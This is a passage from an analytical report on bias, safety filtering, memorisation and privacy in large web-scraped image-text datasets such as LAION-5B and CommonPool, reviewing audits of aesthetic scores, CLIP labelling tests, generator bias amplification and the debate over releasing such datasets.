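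Taylor and colleagues then compared captions above and below the 6.5 cut-off within the set of 1.2 billion images. Captions mentioning women appeared above the cut-off more often than expected by chance, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were over-represented, and Jews and Muslims under-represented. Some of these results are based on very few captions. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 captions above the cut-off, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none.

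Filtering kept a larger share of captions mentioning Asian or African people than of those mentioning European or Caucasian people. This may be because caption writers seldom mention that someone is White. Hong's team found that "white" mostly describes clothes in web captions, so the word is little help in finding captions about White people.

The audit shows a clear effect at a cut-off of 6.5, but only about one in 2,000 of the 1.2 billion images score that high. Researchers often use this small set to refine image generators. The audit doesn't report the same word counts for the much larger set above 5, which Midjourney used, and the imbalance there could be weaker.

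The highest-scoring images also come from a narrower range of websites. The 25 most common web domains supply about 36% of the 1.2 billion images and about 52% of those scored above 6.5. Shops and stock photo sites are prominent in the larger set, while the set above 6.5 has more sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. The predictor therefore often gives its highest scores to pictures by people whose work image generators may replace.

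Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York to see which features of a picture raise its score. The table shows some of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 |
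| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 |

The table supports a narrower claim than the auditors' conclusion that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western taste in art. African, ancient American and Oceanian art has almost the same median score as European sculpture and decorative art, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest of all. Much of the difference between departments seems to depend on whether the images show flat pictures or objects. Oil paintings, Japanese woodblock prints, watercolours and photographs make up 173 of the 177 images that score 6.5 or more, and two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, account for 55 of them. Whatever the cause, a filter that discards pictures of objects still removes more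 from cultures whose art in the museum consists mainly of objects.

A second collection, of 81,444 mostly Western paintings and other works, shows that the predictor also favours realism. It gave scores of 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues suggest that "photorealism" describes what it measures more accurately than "aesthetic quality".

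### Tests with altered faces

Photographs of different people also differ in lighting, pose and style, so scores for existing pictures cannot show which feature raised a picture's score. To separate the features, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, used AI to edit 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits. They tested five models trained to predict which pictures people prefer. For four of these, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score.

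The LAION predictor's score rose with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows and fell with a moustache, which fits the finding that it favours pictures of women. The correlations were modest, between 0.31 and 0.37 in absolute value, and the researchers, who had included the predictor as a control, saw no clear pattern in them.

Tests on edited and generated faces can mislead. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened only the skin in 54 AI-generated pictures and 210 real photographs, then scored every version with four models, including LAION's predictor. On the generated faces, LAION's predictor gave darker skin higher scores. Always keeping the best-scoring of four versions would have resulted in skin about one step darker on the six-step scale that dermatologists use. On the real photographs, the predictor gave lighter skin slightly higher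 scores, but the effect was less than a sixth as large, and keeping the best of four had no measurable effect on skin tone.

On average, the LAION predictor scored the real photographs highest when Xu left them unaltered. Lightening or darkening the skin lowered the score, and making the same change to everything except the skin lowered it by a similar amount. Xu concludes that the predictor mainly penalises changes to the original picture and has little preference for a particular skin tone. Testing only generated faces would have overstated the bias and got its direction wrong.

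Xu made 12 comparisons between generated and real faces, three for each model, and found significant effects in opposite directions in only four. Three of those four involved the same model, HPSv2, and two of its three effects were negligible in size. For another model, PickScore, the effects were smaller on real faces but kept their direction.

These experiments also do not show that a filter treats people equally. Xu compared each photograph with altered copies of itself, but a dataset filter compares photographs of different people. Unaltered portraits of dark-skinned people could still score lower on average, and this method would not detect it.

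In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. ImageReward and a version of HPS, both of which Xu also tested, generally ranked White people highest, even when the accompanying text was a negative word such as "dishonest". The researchers chose race over skin tone because lighting distorts skin tone and race also involves features such as hair. But their pictures were synthetic too, so the rankings could partly reflect how image generators draw different groups. Repeating the comparison with real photographs of similar quality would help settle this.

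### Filters for sexual and violent images

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company prepared the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its image generator. OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise graphic violence and sexual content from the image alone. It set the cut-offs to catch nearly all such images, reasoning that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

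OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced mostly images of men, and the filtered copy produced almost only images of men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. This shift is small compared with the visible change in the images, so the loss may have been larger for certain kinds of picture, or the model may have amplified it. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

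To correct the shift, OpenAI made some of the remaining images count for more in training. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and a filter removes 200 of the women and 100 of the men. The 300 pictures of women that remain are 3/7 of the filtered set, compared with 1/2 before. Each should therefore count (1/2) / (3/7) = 7/6 times, or about 1.17. The 400 pictures of men are 4/7 of the filtered set, so each should count (1/2) / (4/7) = 7/8 times. The weighted totals are then equal again:

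300 × 7/6 = 350 and 400 × 7/8 = 350

In practice, OpenAI did not label the people in its images. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to guess which dataset an image came from, and calculated

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, a classifier that recognised only gender would give a picture of a woman a 7/13 chance of coming from the unfiltered set and a 6/13 chance of coming from the filtered one. The ratio of these chances is 7/6, the weight calculated above. OpenAI deliberately kept its classifier simple because a very accurate one might have learned to imitate the safety filter instead of recognising the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer.

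After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures for the problem prompts were much closer to the unfiltered model's. But the method only restores the balance of the original data, so a generator that drew mostly male CEOs before filtering would do so again. Reweighting also cannot bring back what the filter removed. If the filter had deleted every picture of women swimming, giving extra weight to portraits of women would not teach a model what a female swimmer looks like.

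OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and, the company says, reduced the model's bias against generating women. The card does not report how many more images the change kept or how it affected the captions. DALL·E 3's default pictures of people tended to show women, but many other changes to the model could have contributed.

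Developers have since become more secretive. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI's description of its 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data. Outsiders cannot tell from this what the filters removed or whether anyone corrected for the removals.

### Publishing scores instead of cut-offs

All of these filters keep or discard items by comparing a score with a cut-off that someone has to choose. If dataset builders published the raw scores, as Birhane and colleagues propose, a developer could try different cut-offs and check how many pictures of women each would remove along with the pornography.

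LAION published the similarity score of every pair it kept, so users can raise the threshold but cannot lower it, because the pairs that scored below it are not in the dataset. To let users choose any threshold, a dataset builder would have to release everything it collected, including the worst material. Publishing a score for sexual content would also make that content easier to find, since anyone could sort the dataset by that score.

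Publishing scores also leaves the filtering to users, who may not do it. LAION said that its tags were imperfect and should be used "responsibly", and Buschek and Thorp object that it gave no further advice on what that might involve. They call this a convenient way to avoid responsibility. Users who do filter may not choose their own cut-off. LAION published the aesthetic score of each image in its subsets, but 6.5 still became a common cut-off in research.

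Moving the cut-off does not correct a biased score. If a classifier gives harmless pictures of women higher scores for sexual content than similar pictures of men, any cut-off in that range will remove more of the pictures of women. Hong's team therefore wants builders to justify each filter and test it for such differences before they use it. Taylor and colleagues recommend replacing general aesthetic scores with descriptive ones. Developers could then select for photorealism if they want realistic photographs, or ignore that score if they want abstract paintings.

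## How far dataset bias predicts model bias

Imbalances in a dataset cause most of their harm through the models trained on it. OpenAI's filtering experiment is direct evidence that models learn these imbalances, because filtering the training data changed the share of women in its image generator's pictures of CEOs. Such experiments are rare because training a large model twice is expensive, so most researchers instead compare existing models with their training data.

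### Predicting gender bias from captions

Girrbach and colleagues made this comparison using their gender labels for the people in LAION-400M. They took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that each appear in at least 100 captions. For each word, they collected the images whose captions contain it, kept those that show only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women.

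They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate each word with women or men. For this they needed a set of pictures of women, F, and a set of pictures of men, M. The bias score for a word *c* is

d(c) = [mean of cos(x, c) over F − mean of cos(y, c) over M] / [standard deviation of cos(w, c) over F and M together]

Suppose "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.23 to the pictures of women and 0.21 to the pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The score is then 1, which means the pictures of women are on average one standard deviation closer to "nurse" than the pictures of men. A negative score means the word is closer to the pictures of men.

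Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts each word's bias score from its share of women in the dataset, and calculated how well the line fits:

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − d̄)²

Here d̂ is the line's prediction for a word and d̄ is the average score of all words. R² is 1 if every word lies exactly on the line, and 0 if knowing the dataset's share of women does not improve the prediction.

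R² was 0.71 when the pictures in F and M came from LAION-400M, 0.64 when they came from another collection of photographs, and 0.57 when they were synthetic faces. The synthetic faces may be the cleanest test because they have little background. A photograph of a woman may also show a hospital ward, which brings it closer to "nurse" for reasons unrelated to gender.

The team prompted two early versions of Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "A picture of a sailor". For each word, they stopped once they had 100 pictures that showed one person of recognisable gender, or after 500 attempts. Comparing the share of women in these pictures with the share in LAION-400M gave an R² of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the team had to assume that LAION-400M has similar proportions.

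Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That percentage is R², which measures how well the line predicts differences between words, not how large the bias is. For example, if women were 30%, 40% and 50% of three occupations in the dataset and 10%, 30% and 50% in a model's pictures, R² would be 1, even though the model had exaggerated the imbalance.

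The team also trained no new models, so the result is a correlation. "Nurse" is associated with women across the web, and the bias of a model trained on a different web dataset might match LAION-400M's counts almost as well. To prove that the counts cause the bias, someone would have to change the share of women for some words, retrain the model, and check that its bias changed for those words and not for others. OpenAI's experiment came close to this, which makes a causal link plausible.

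The cause of the remaining 30–40% is unclear. Fitting curves instead of a straight line raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03. The team suspects indirect links, in which a word picks up a gender association from other words that often appear with it. The fit was worse for a second list of 356 words, probably because that list includes adjectives that often describe things other than people.

The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appear with pictures of non-White people. If a group makes up 2% of the people in a dataset, a word that appears in 100 captions would come with only about two pictures of that group. The regression therefore does not show whether models learn the association between crime words and pictures of Black and Middle Eastern people.

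### Labelling portraits

A better-known experiment did test models for this association. In the first version of their study of hateful captions, Birhane and colleagues examined whether CLIP models label people differently when trained on the larger LAION dataset. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose paid subjects stated their own race and gender and wore identical grey T-shirts in front of a plain background.

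For each portrait, the model had to choose among eight captions of the form "A photo of a criminal". The labels were "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All but the first came from a similar test in the paper by Radford and colleagues that introduced CLIP. The table gives the share of portraits for which the model chose a given label. All three models use the ViT-L/14 architecture and have 428 million parameters.

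| Training data | "Human being", all portraits | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed dataset | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

When trained on the larger LAION dataset, the model chose "human being" half as often and called Black men criminals more than five times as often. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

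The peer-reviewed version adds smaller models, and their results go the other way. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, report these shares of Black men labelled "criminal":

| Model | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (428 million parameters) | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (150 million) | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| ViT-B/32 (151 million) | 99.5% | 79.6% |

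With more data, the large model did much worse on this test and both small models did better. The paper covers 14 models, but only these three architectures have versions trained on both datasets, and several of the 14 come from the same training run, saved one epoch (a pass through the data) apart. Conflicting results from three architectures are not enough to establish a general effect of dataset size.

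Every model labelled Black and Latino people "criminal" more often than White and Asian people, whichever dataset it was trained on. The relative gap can grow even when the rates fall. ViT-B/16 labelled Black men "criminal" 1.4 times as often as White men when trained on LAION-400M (89.0% against 62.6%), and 1.8 times as often when trained on LAION-2B-en (49.5% against 26.9%).

### How much depends on the labels

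The only inoffensive label in this test is "a photo of a human being". People rarely caption a portrait that way because, as Kamath and colleagues explain, writers leave out what everyone can see. Radford and colleagues had also offered 14 labels for race and gender, so each face had a suitable harmless label. In their test, the share of pictures given a crime-related label ranged from 1.3% to 24.9% across racial groups. They thought the choice of labels could itself be a source of bias, and ran the test again with the label "child" added.

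The portraits may also look like police mugshots, since they show neutral faces against a blank background. This could explain why ViT-L/14, when trained on LAION-2B-en, labelled 61% of the White men "criminal" too.

Most of the large model's change was from one offensive label to another. For Black men, "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points, "suspicious person" fell by 65, and "human being" rose by about one. The first model had therefore already given an offensive label to nearly all of the men whom the second labeled "criminal".

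Such a change can come from a very small difference in similarity. To turn the cosine similarities into scores that add up to 1, Birhane and colleagues used a softmax function with a multiplier of 100, following the example code for the models:

score of label j = exp(100 × cos_j) / Σ exp(100 × cos_k)

If only two labels were available, similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 would give scores of 73% and 27%, while similarities of 0.25 and 0.22 would give 95% and 5%. The rise in the average "criminal" score for Black men from 0.22 to 0.65 may therefore reflect a change of only a few hundredths in similarity.

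The multiplier does not affect which label comes first, so it cannot have produced the rise from 14.0% to 77.4%. But the portraits are deliberately alike, so if "criminal" moves slightly ahead of "suspicious person" for one, it probably does so for many others. The 93 portraits of Black men therefore provide much less evidence than 93 unrelated photographs would.

The two versions of ViT-L/14 differ in amount of training as well as data. Judging by their file names, the first was trained on about 13 billion examples, counting repeats, and the second on 32 billion. The 12.4% in the peer-reviewed paper seems to be the average of two checkpoints saved an epoch apart, one of which would have classified 10 of the 93 Black men as criminals and the other 13. The result was therefore fairly stable at the end of that training run, but we don't know how much it would vary if someone repeated the training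 from a different random start.

Birhane and colleagues concede that other labels, caption wordings or architectures could easily reverse the results. They reply that they made the most standard choice at every step and still found a serious problem. This is a good reason to distrust these models with pictures of people, but a weaker reason to blame the size of the dataset, because the same standard choices gave the opposite trend in the smaller models.

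Gadre and colleagues' findings largely agree with those of the experiment. Their models, trained on data from CommonPool, gave non-human labels such as "gorilla" to at most 0.1% of the faces in any group, whereas Radford and colleagues had found such labels for up to 14.4%. The LAION models' scores for non-human labels were also close to zero, although one passage in the peer-reviewed paper contradicts this. Gadre and colleagues also found that their models gave crime-related labels to a significant portion of people. The comparison is imperfect because many of the CommonPool models were trained on pictures with blurred faces.

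### Other comparisons of CLIP models

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, repeated the comparison of LAION datasets using different labels and pictures. They used about 11,000 faces from FairFace, which has similar numbers of people from each racial group, and 4,934 photographs of people in everyday scenes from PATA. They measured inequality between two groups by the larger relative gap, which they call "max skew". If a model gives a crime label to 12% of Black men and 8% of White men, the skew is (12 − 8) / 8, or 0.5. For race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups.

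The table shows their results for crime labels. The first figure in each cell is for models trained on 400 million LAION pairs, and the second is for models trained on 2 billion.

| Pictures | Model | Gender skew | Race skew | Share given a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | ViT-B/32 | 0.45, 1.07 | 1.64, 1.30 | 6%, 5% |
| FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 2.18, 2.65 | 2.76, 4.02 | 3%, 3% |
| PATA | ViT-B/32 | 1.86, 1.98 | 0.69, 1.34 | 8%, 7% |
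| PATA | ViT-L/14 | 3.10, 1.24 | 2.18, 4.64 | 8%, 7% |

With more data, the share of people given a crime label barely changed, even for ViT-L/14, the architecture in which it had risen sharply with Birhane and colleagues' labels. The skew in crime labels usually rose, and the paper concludes that more data increased bias. But across all three kinds of label it tested (crime, warmth and competence), the skew rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10, which is too even a split to support a general rule.

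Max skew is also unstable when a label is rare. If 3% of one group and 1% of another get a crime label, the skew is 2. If the second figure falls to 0.6%, the skew doubles to 4, although the model has mislabelled fewer people. Skew can also fall while the model mislabels more people. When Al Sahili and colleagues applied a correction method to OpenAI's smaller CLIP model, the gender skew on FairFace fell from 1.19 to 0.11, but the share of faces with a crime label rose from 8% to 28%, with increases for both men and women.

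The paper mainly concludes that the source of the data matters more than its quantity. According to its summary, models trained on LAION data were fairer on gender and less fair on race than models trained on OpenAI's data. For crime labels, its table mostly shows the opposite, with higher gender skew for LAION-400M in three of four comparisons and lower race skew in three of four. The differences between sources are often large, but which source is fairer depends on the model and the test.

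Larger surveys also suggest that training data affects model bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of dataset significantly influenced bias, particularly among datasets filtered automatically to improve benchmark scores. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) compared over 100 models and found that those trained on CommonPool tended to be fairer but less accurate than those trained on DataComp's filtered data.

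This fits the evidence that filtering removes some groups more than others. But a model that guesses at random treats every group alike, so some of the CommonPool models may look fair only because they are bad at the task.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models for reliance on misleading cues, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of car. Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.68), but size had almost no correlation with performance on the test with several misleading cues at once (0.05). Accuracy on the worst-served group was more consistently related to the size and quality of the training data than to model size. All three surveys used existing models, so developers who chose better data may also have trained their models better in other ways.

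Models trained on more data may also learn subtler prejudices. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied the snap judgements that people make from faces, such as whether a stranger looks trustworthy. The larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely the structure of its judgements resembled that of human judgements. This kind of bias may also have affected the portrait experiment, where Birhane and colleagues found in preliminary checks that the "criminal" label was strongly correlated with facial measurements such as the ratio of width to height.

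### Whether image generators exaggerate the bias

Stable Diffusion seems to amplify the imbalances in its training data rather than just reproduce them. Seshadri and colleagues found that women make up 25% of the engineers in the training data but only 10% of those in the images it generates. Friedrich and colleagues also concluded that the model amplifies bias.

Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification as

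A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, this gives 40 − 25, or 15 points. They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They left out occupations in which the majority gender differed between the training and generated pictures. Amplification averaged 12.57 points.

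However, the prompts differ from the training captions. More than half of the captions (59.5%) state the person's gender, often because that gender is unusual for the job, while the prompts never state it. The same word can also mean different things in captions and prompts. "President" in a caption often refers to the head of a company or club, but given the prompt "a photo of the face of a president", the model generates an image of a national leader, often an American one. The researchers therefore recalculated the result using only the training captions that resemble the prompts.

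| Training captions used | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |

Another test used the training captions themselves as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but that figure understates how much bias the model adds. When a caption says "female mechanic", the model draws a woman almost every time, so its pictures match the data. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of the model's own contribution.

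The remaining amplification also depends on the prompt. With both restrictions, it was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of". The model generated mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work". The researchers could not fully explain these differences.

Seshadri and colleagues argue convincingly that the mismatch between captions and prompts causes most of the apparent amplification. The cause makes no difference to someone who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten, but it does change the remedy. A developer could add pictures of female engineers until the dataset was evenly split, and the model might still draw men if all the new captions said "female engineer". The added pictures would need captions that just say "engineer". Seshadri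 and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people write.

The same problem may explain part of what Girrbach and colleagues' regression did not. They counted every caption containing a word, including captions that specified a gender, but their Stable Diffusion prompts did not specify one.

Some of a generator's bias may come from outside its image dataset. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with CLIP's text network, which OpenAI trained on its own closed data. Wolfe and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion models using this network also learn CLIP's biased impressions of faces. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate CLIP's influence from LAION's.

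### Duplicates and memorised pictures

Models can also memorize individual pictures, especially those that appear many times in the training data. This is a concern for LAION-2B-en, where roughly 700 million pairs, nearly 30% of the total, are duplicates.

Repetition leads to copying because of how an image generator learns. During training, the model is given a picture with random noise added, along with its caption. It predicts the noise and is adjusted to reduce its error. If a caption such as "red car" comes with thousands of different pictures, the model does best by learning what they have in common, but if a caption always comes with the same picture, it does best by learning that picture. A thousand copies of the picture give it a thousand times as many chances to do so as a single copy. Someone who later types that caption may get the original back almost unchanged.

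Birhane and colleagues cite research by Carlini and colleagues showing that image generators can reproduce training pictures that appeared more than once. LAION had told Human Rights Watch that models trained on its data could not reproduce personal data exactly, but as a general claim this is hard to reconcile with that research. The risk of reproduction is probably low for a child's photograph that appears on one web page, and higher for pictures that many sites copy, such as some of the résumés in CommonPool.

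The 30% figure does not measure this risk, because the 700 million pairs could be 350 million pictures that appear twice each or 700,000 that appear a thousand times each. The second case would lead to far more copying. An audit would need to report how many pictures have ten, a hundred or a thousand copies.

Removing duplicates before training should reduce copying, but it would not stop a model from learning who people are. CLIP can link a face to a name even though it does not generate images. In an identity inference attack, someone gives the model photographs of a person and a list of possible names. If the model picks the right name, the person was probably in its training data. Birhane and colleagues cite work by Hintersdorf and colleagues in which models trained on LAION-400M revealed information about people who appeared fewer than 25 times in the dataset.

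## Whether such datasets should be released

Dataset builders can prevent more harm before publication than after it, because a trained model keeps what it learned from image-text pairs even if the builders later delete them. People who disagree about releasing these datasets often compare them with different alternatives. LAION compares open datasets with the secret ones of large companies, child-safety researchers compare them with datasets that builders have checked first, and privacy scholars question whether anyone should scrape the web indiscriminately.

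### The case for open data

LAION argues that researchers need open data to study how models work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training data for their closed models, and Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, also come without it. Outsiders can't repeat the training or trace a model's behaviour to its data. LAION also calls openness "the most effective and safe" approach, because anyone can inspect the data and help improve it. When LAION released LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues argued that openness would let researchers investigate "pitfalls and dangers" that might otherwise go unreported.

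Later research supports the argument that releasing datasets helps researchers study models. Girrbach and colleagues could compare the gender balance of LAION-400M with the bias of CLIP models because both were public. Outside researchers can't do the same for OpenAI's original CLIP, because OpenAI has disclosed little more about its data than that they came from crawling the web and from existing collections. Birhane and colleagues found an explanation of how OpenAI assembled the captions only in a GitHub reply by one of the dataset's builders.

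But LAION goes too far in calling such research "fully reproducible". When Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled links from Re-LAION-5B, fewer than half still returned the original image. A team that downloads the dataset today gets a different and much smaller set of images than the one used to train models in 2022, so it can repeat LAION's method but not the exact experiment.

The argument that releasing datasets makes them safer is weaker. LAION compares open datasets to open-source software, where many people look for faults and the maintainers fix them. Birhane and colleagues published an audit of LAION-400M within about two months of its release. But LAION-5B had been public for more than a year and a half before Thiel reported that it contained links to child abuse images, and by then developers had trained Stable Diffusion on it. Software users can install a corrected version in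 minutes, but correcting a dataset does not change the models already trained on it, which their developers would have to train again.

LAION's team also knew that its filters might have missed illegal material. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse*, a researcher asked about such material on Discord and was told there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

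### Objections to releasing first

Birhane and colleagues could not have done their audit without an open dataset. They criticise how much less work it takes to collect data carelessly than to clean it up afterwards. Software collected LAION-400M, but the auditors had to look at violent pornography to find out what was in it. Cleaning LAION-5B took eight months and help from two child-protection organisations. LAION replies that a non-profit with limited resources cannot "single-handedly rectify" everything on the public web. That is true, but a dataset builder still decides which parts of the web to republish.

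Thiel thought a scrape of the whole web should have stayed within a research operation, "if anything". According to PetaPixel, he said it should not have been open-sourced "without a lot more rigorous attention".

For known abuse images, this objection is very strong. LAION's program already downloaded every picture to score it with CLIP, so hashing each file would have added little work. Most of the effort would have gone into reaching an agreement with the organisations that keep the hash lists, which LAION later did. The objection is harder to apply to stereotypes, hateful captions or personal details, because no list can identify them. Someone would have to decide how many errors are acceptable in a dataset of five billion pairs, and Thiel's phrase contains no standard for deciding this.

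Hong and colleagues want the law to "meaningfully limit the development of AI built upon indiscriminate scraping". They compare a dataset to a plant's root and the models trained on it to the leaves, and argue that dealing with the root is more effective than dealing with each leaf. This makes sense for CommonPool, a single table that may be used to train many models. But a rule that only restricted publication would not affect private scrapes, which can be larger. Wang and colleagues' dataset at Google DeepMind, for example, has 100 billion pairs, nearly eight times as many as CommonPool. To cover both public and private datasets, a law would have to restrict collection itself, which could also hinder web archives and academic research.

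### Companies that keep their data closed

In 2022, Google researchers announced the image generator Imagen but did not release it, partly because of its training data. They had trained it on LAION-400M and about 460 million image-text pairs from Google's internal datasets. They wrote that LAION-400M was known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and that there was a risk Imagen had learned from this material.

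Withholding Imagen kept the public from using a model that might produce such images, but it did nothing for the people whose pictures Google had used. By the end of 2023, Google was selling access to a successor, Imagen 2, without naming its training datasets. Google had also been much more specific about the faults of the public data used to train Imagen than about those of its own data. It said only that part of Imagen's whole training set had been filtered for pornography and toxic language.

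Other companies now disclose less about their training data than they did. In 2023, OpenAI declined to describe the data behind GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Stability AI has also become vaguer about the data behind Stable Diffusion. Audits may have contributed, since a company that names an open dataset can be criticized for the faults already found in it, but lawsuits and competition are at least as likely to be the cause.

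Keeping a dataset private better protects the people in the pictures. Anyone can download CommonPool and look for passports, while far fewer people can see a passport in a company's private dataset, unless a model reproduces it. But outsiders then have to trust the company to look for such documents and report what it finds.

### What a table of links does

When it withdrew LAION-5B, LAION said its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images". This is accurate, and LAION did not distribute the images itself. But the dataset is useless for training until someone downloads them, so every user has to scrape the web again, as Hong and colleagues point out about CommonPool. A picture on a family blog with a few dozen readers then ends up on the computers of everyone who downloads the full set of images.

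Links let owners keep a picture from later users by taking it down, but someone who buys a lapsed web domain can put any picture at the old addresses and so insert images into the training data of everyone who downloads the dataset later. LAION's hashes from early 2023 guard against this by letting users check that each file is the original.

### What withdrawal does

LAION-5B was unavailable from LAION for just over eight months, but people who already had a copy could keep using it. When LAION released the cleaned version, it urged laboratories still using the old one to switch.

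Models trained on the old dataset also remain available. LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of Re-LAION's research-safe edition lists 33 models as trained or refined on it. One of them, idefics-80b-instruct, was last updated in October 2023, ten months before Re-LAION came out, so its developers must have used the original data. The list probably includes it because the new dataset took over the old one's page. Anyone who relied on the list would wrongly conclude that the model's training data had been cleaned.

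Withdrawing one dataset may also leave the same links available in another. According to Hong and colleagues, CommonPool's builders say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. CommonPool's safety filters should have removed many of the worst images, but an ordinary photograph of a child could be in both datasets, in which case deleting it from LAION-5B would do little to protect the child.

Withdrawing a dataset mostly affects people who don't yet have a copy, including auditors. Girrbach and colleagues could study LAION-400M after its withdrawal because they had images from a 2022 download. A team without a copy could not have checked their work. LAION was still right to withdraw LAION-5B, because each new download could have put illegal images on another computer. For milder problems, such as an imbalance between men and women, withdrawal would prevent little harm and make the imbalance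 harder to study.

### Licences and actual use

Companies built products with LAION-5B even though LAION advised using it only for research. CommonPool's builders also wrote that they did not condone its use in deployed models, but they released it under CC BY 4.0, which allows that use. The licence covers only the table of image links and captions, so it grants no rights to the images.

The DataComp datasets had 2.2 million downloads, half a million of them in October 2024, though one user may download a dataset many times. Hong and colleagues found posts on the project's GitHub page from users who said they were downloading CommonPool for a company, but could not tell whether this was for research or a product.

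Re-LAION-5B has a similar contradiction. Users must agree to use it for research, but LAION released it under Apache 2.0, a software licence that also permits commercial use. A licence that prohibited commercial use would give dataset builders a clearer legal basis for complaint, but it would be hard to enforce because companies seldom disclose their training data.

### Between open and closed

**Gated access** means that people must identify themselves or accept conditions before they can download a dataset. For Re-LAION-5B, they give their affiliation and contact details. The gate has not stopped people from using the dataset, as the English research-safe part had 4,269 downloads in a recent month. Gating lets the builder record who took the data and discourages casual misuse, but it cannot stop an approved user from passing the data on. Requiring an institutional affiliation can also exclude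 useful critics. Vinay Prabhu was an independent researcher when he co-wrote the 2021 audit of LAION-400M.

Checks before release take time and remove some harmless material. CommonPool's builders lost about 3.2 billion image-text pairs to their safety filters. They could still have checked more with little extra work. Hong and colleagues' test of the face blurring, for example, required people to look at only 1,445 pictures.

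Some checks would remove far more. Birhane and colleagues cite research by Matic and others, who ran a classifier on a billion web addresses from Common Crawl. It classed 155 million of them as covering subjects that European privacy law treats as sensitive, such as health and religion. A dataset builder could lose 15% of the pages and still have enough data, since CLIP filtering discards about 90% of the pairs. But the discarded pages would include those of patients' groups and gay rights organisations, so the remaining data would represent the people these groups serve even less well.

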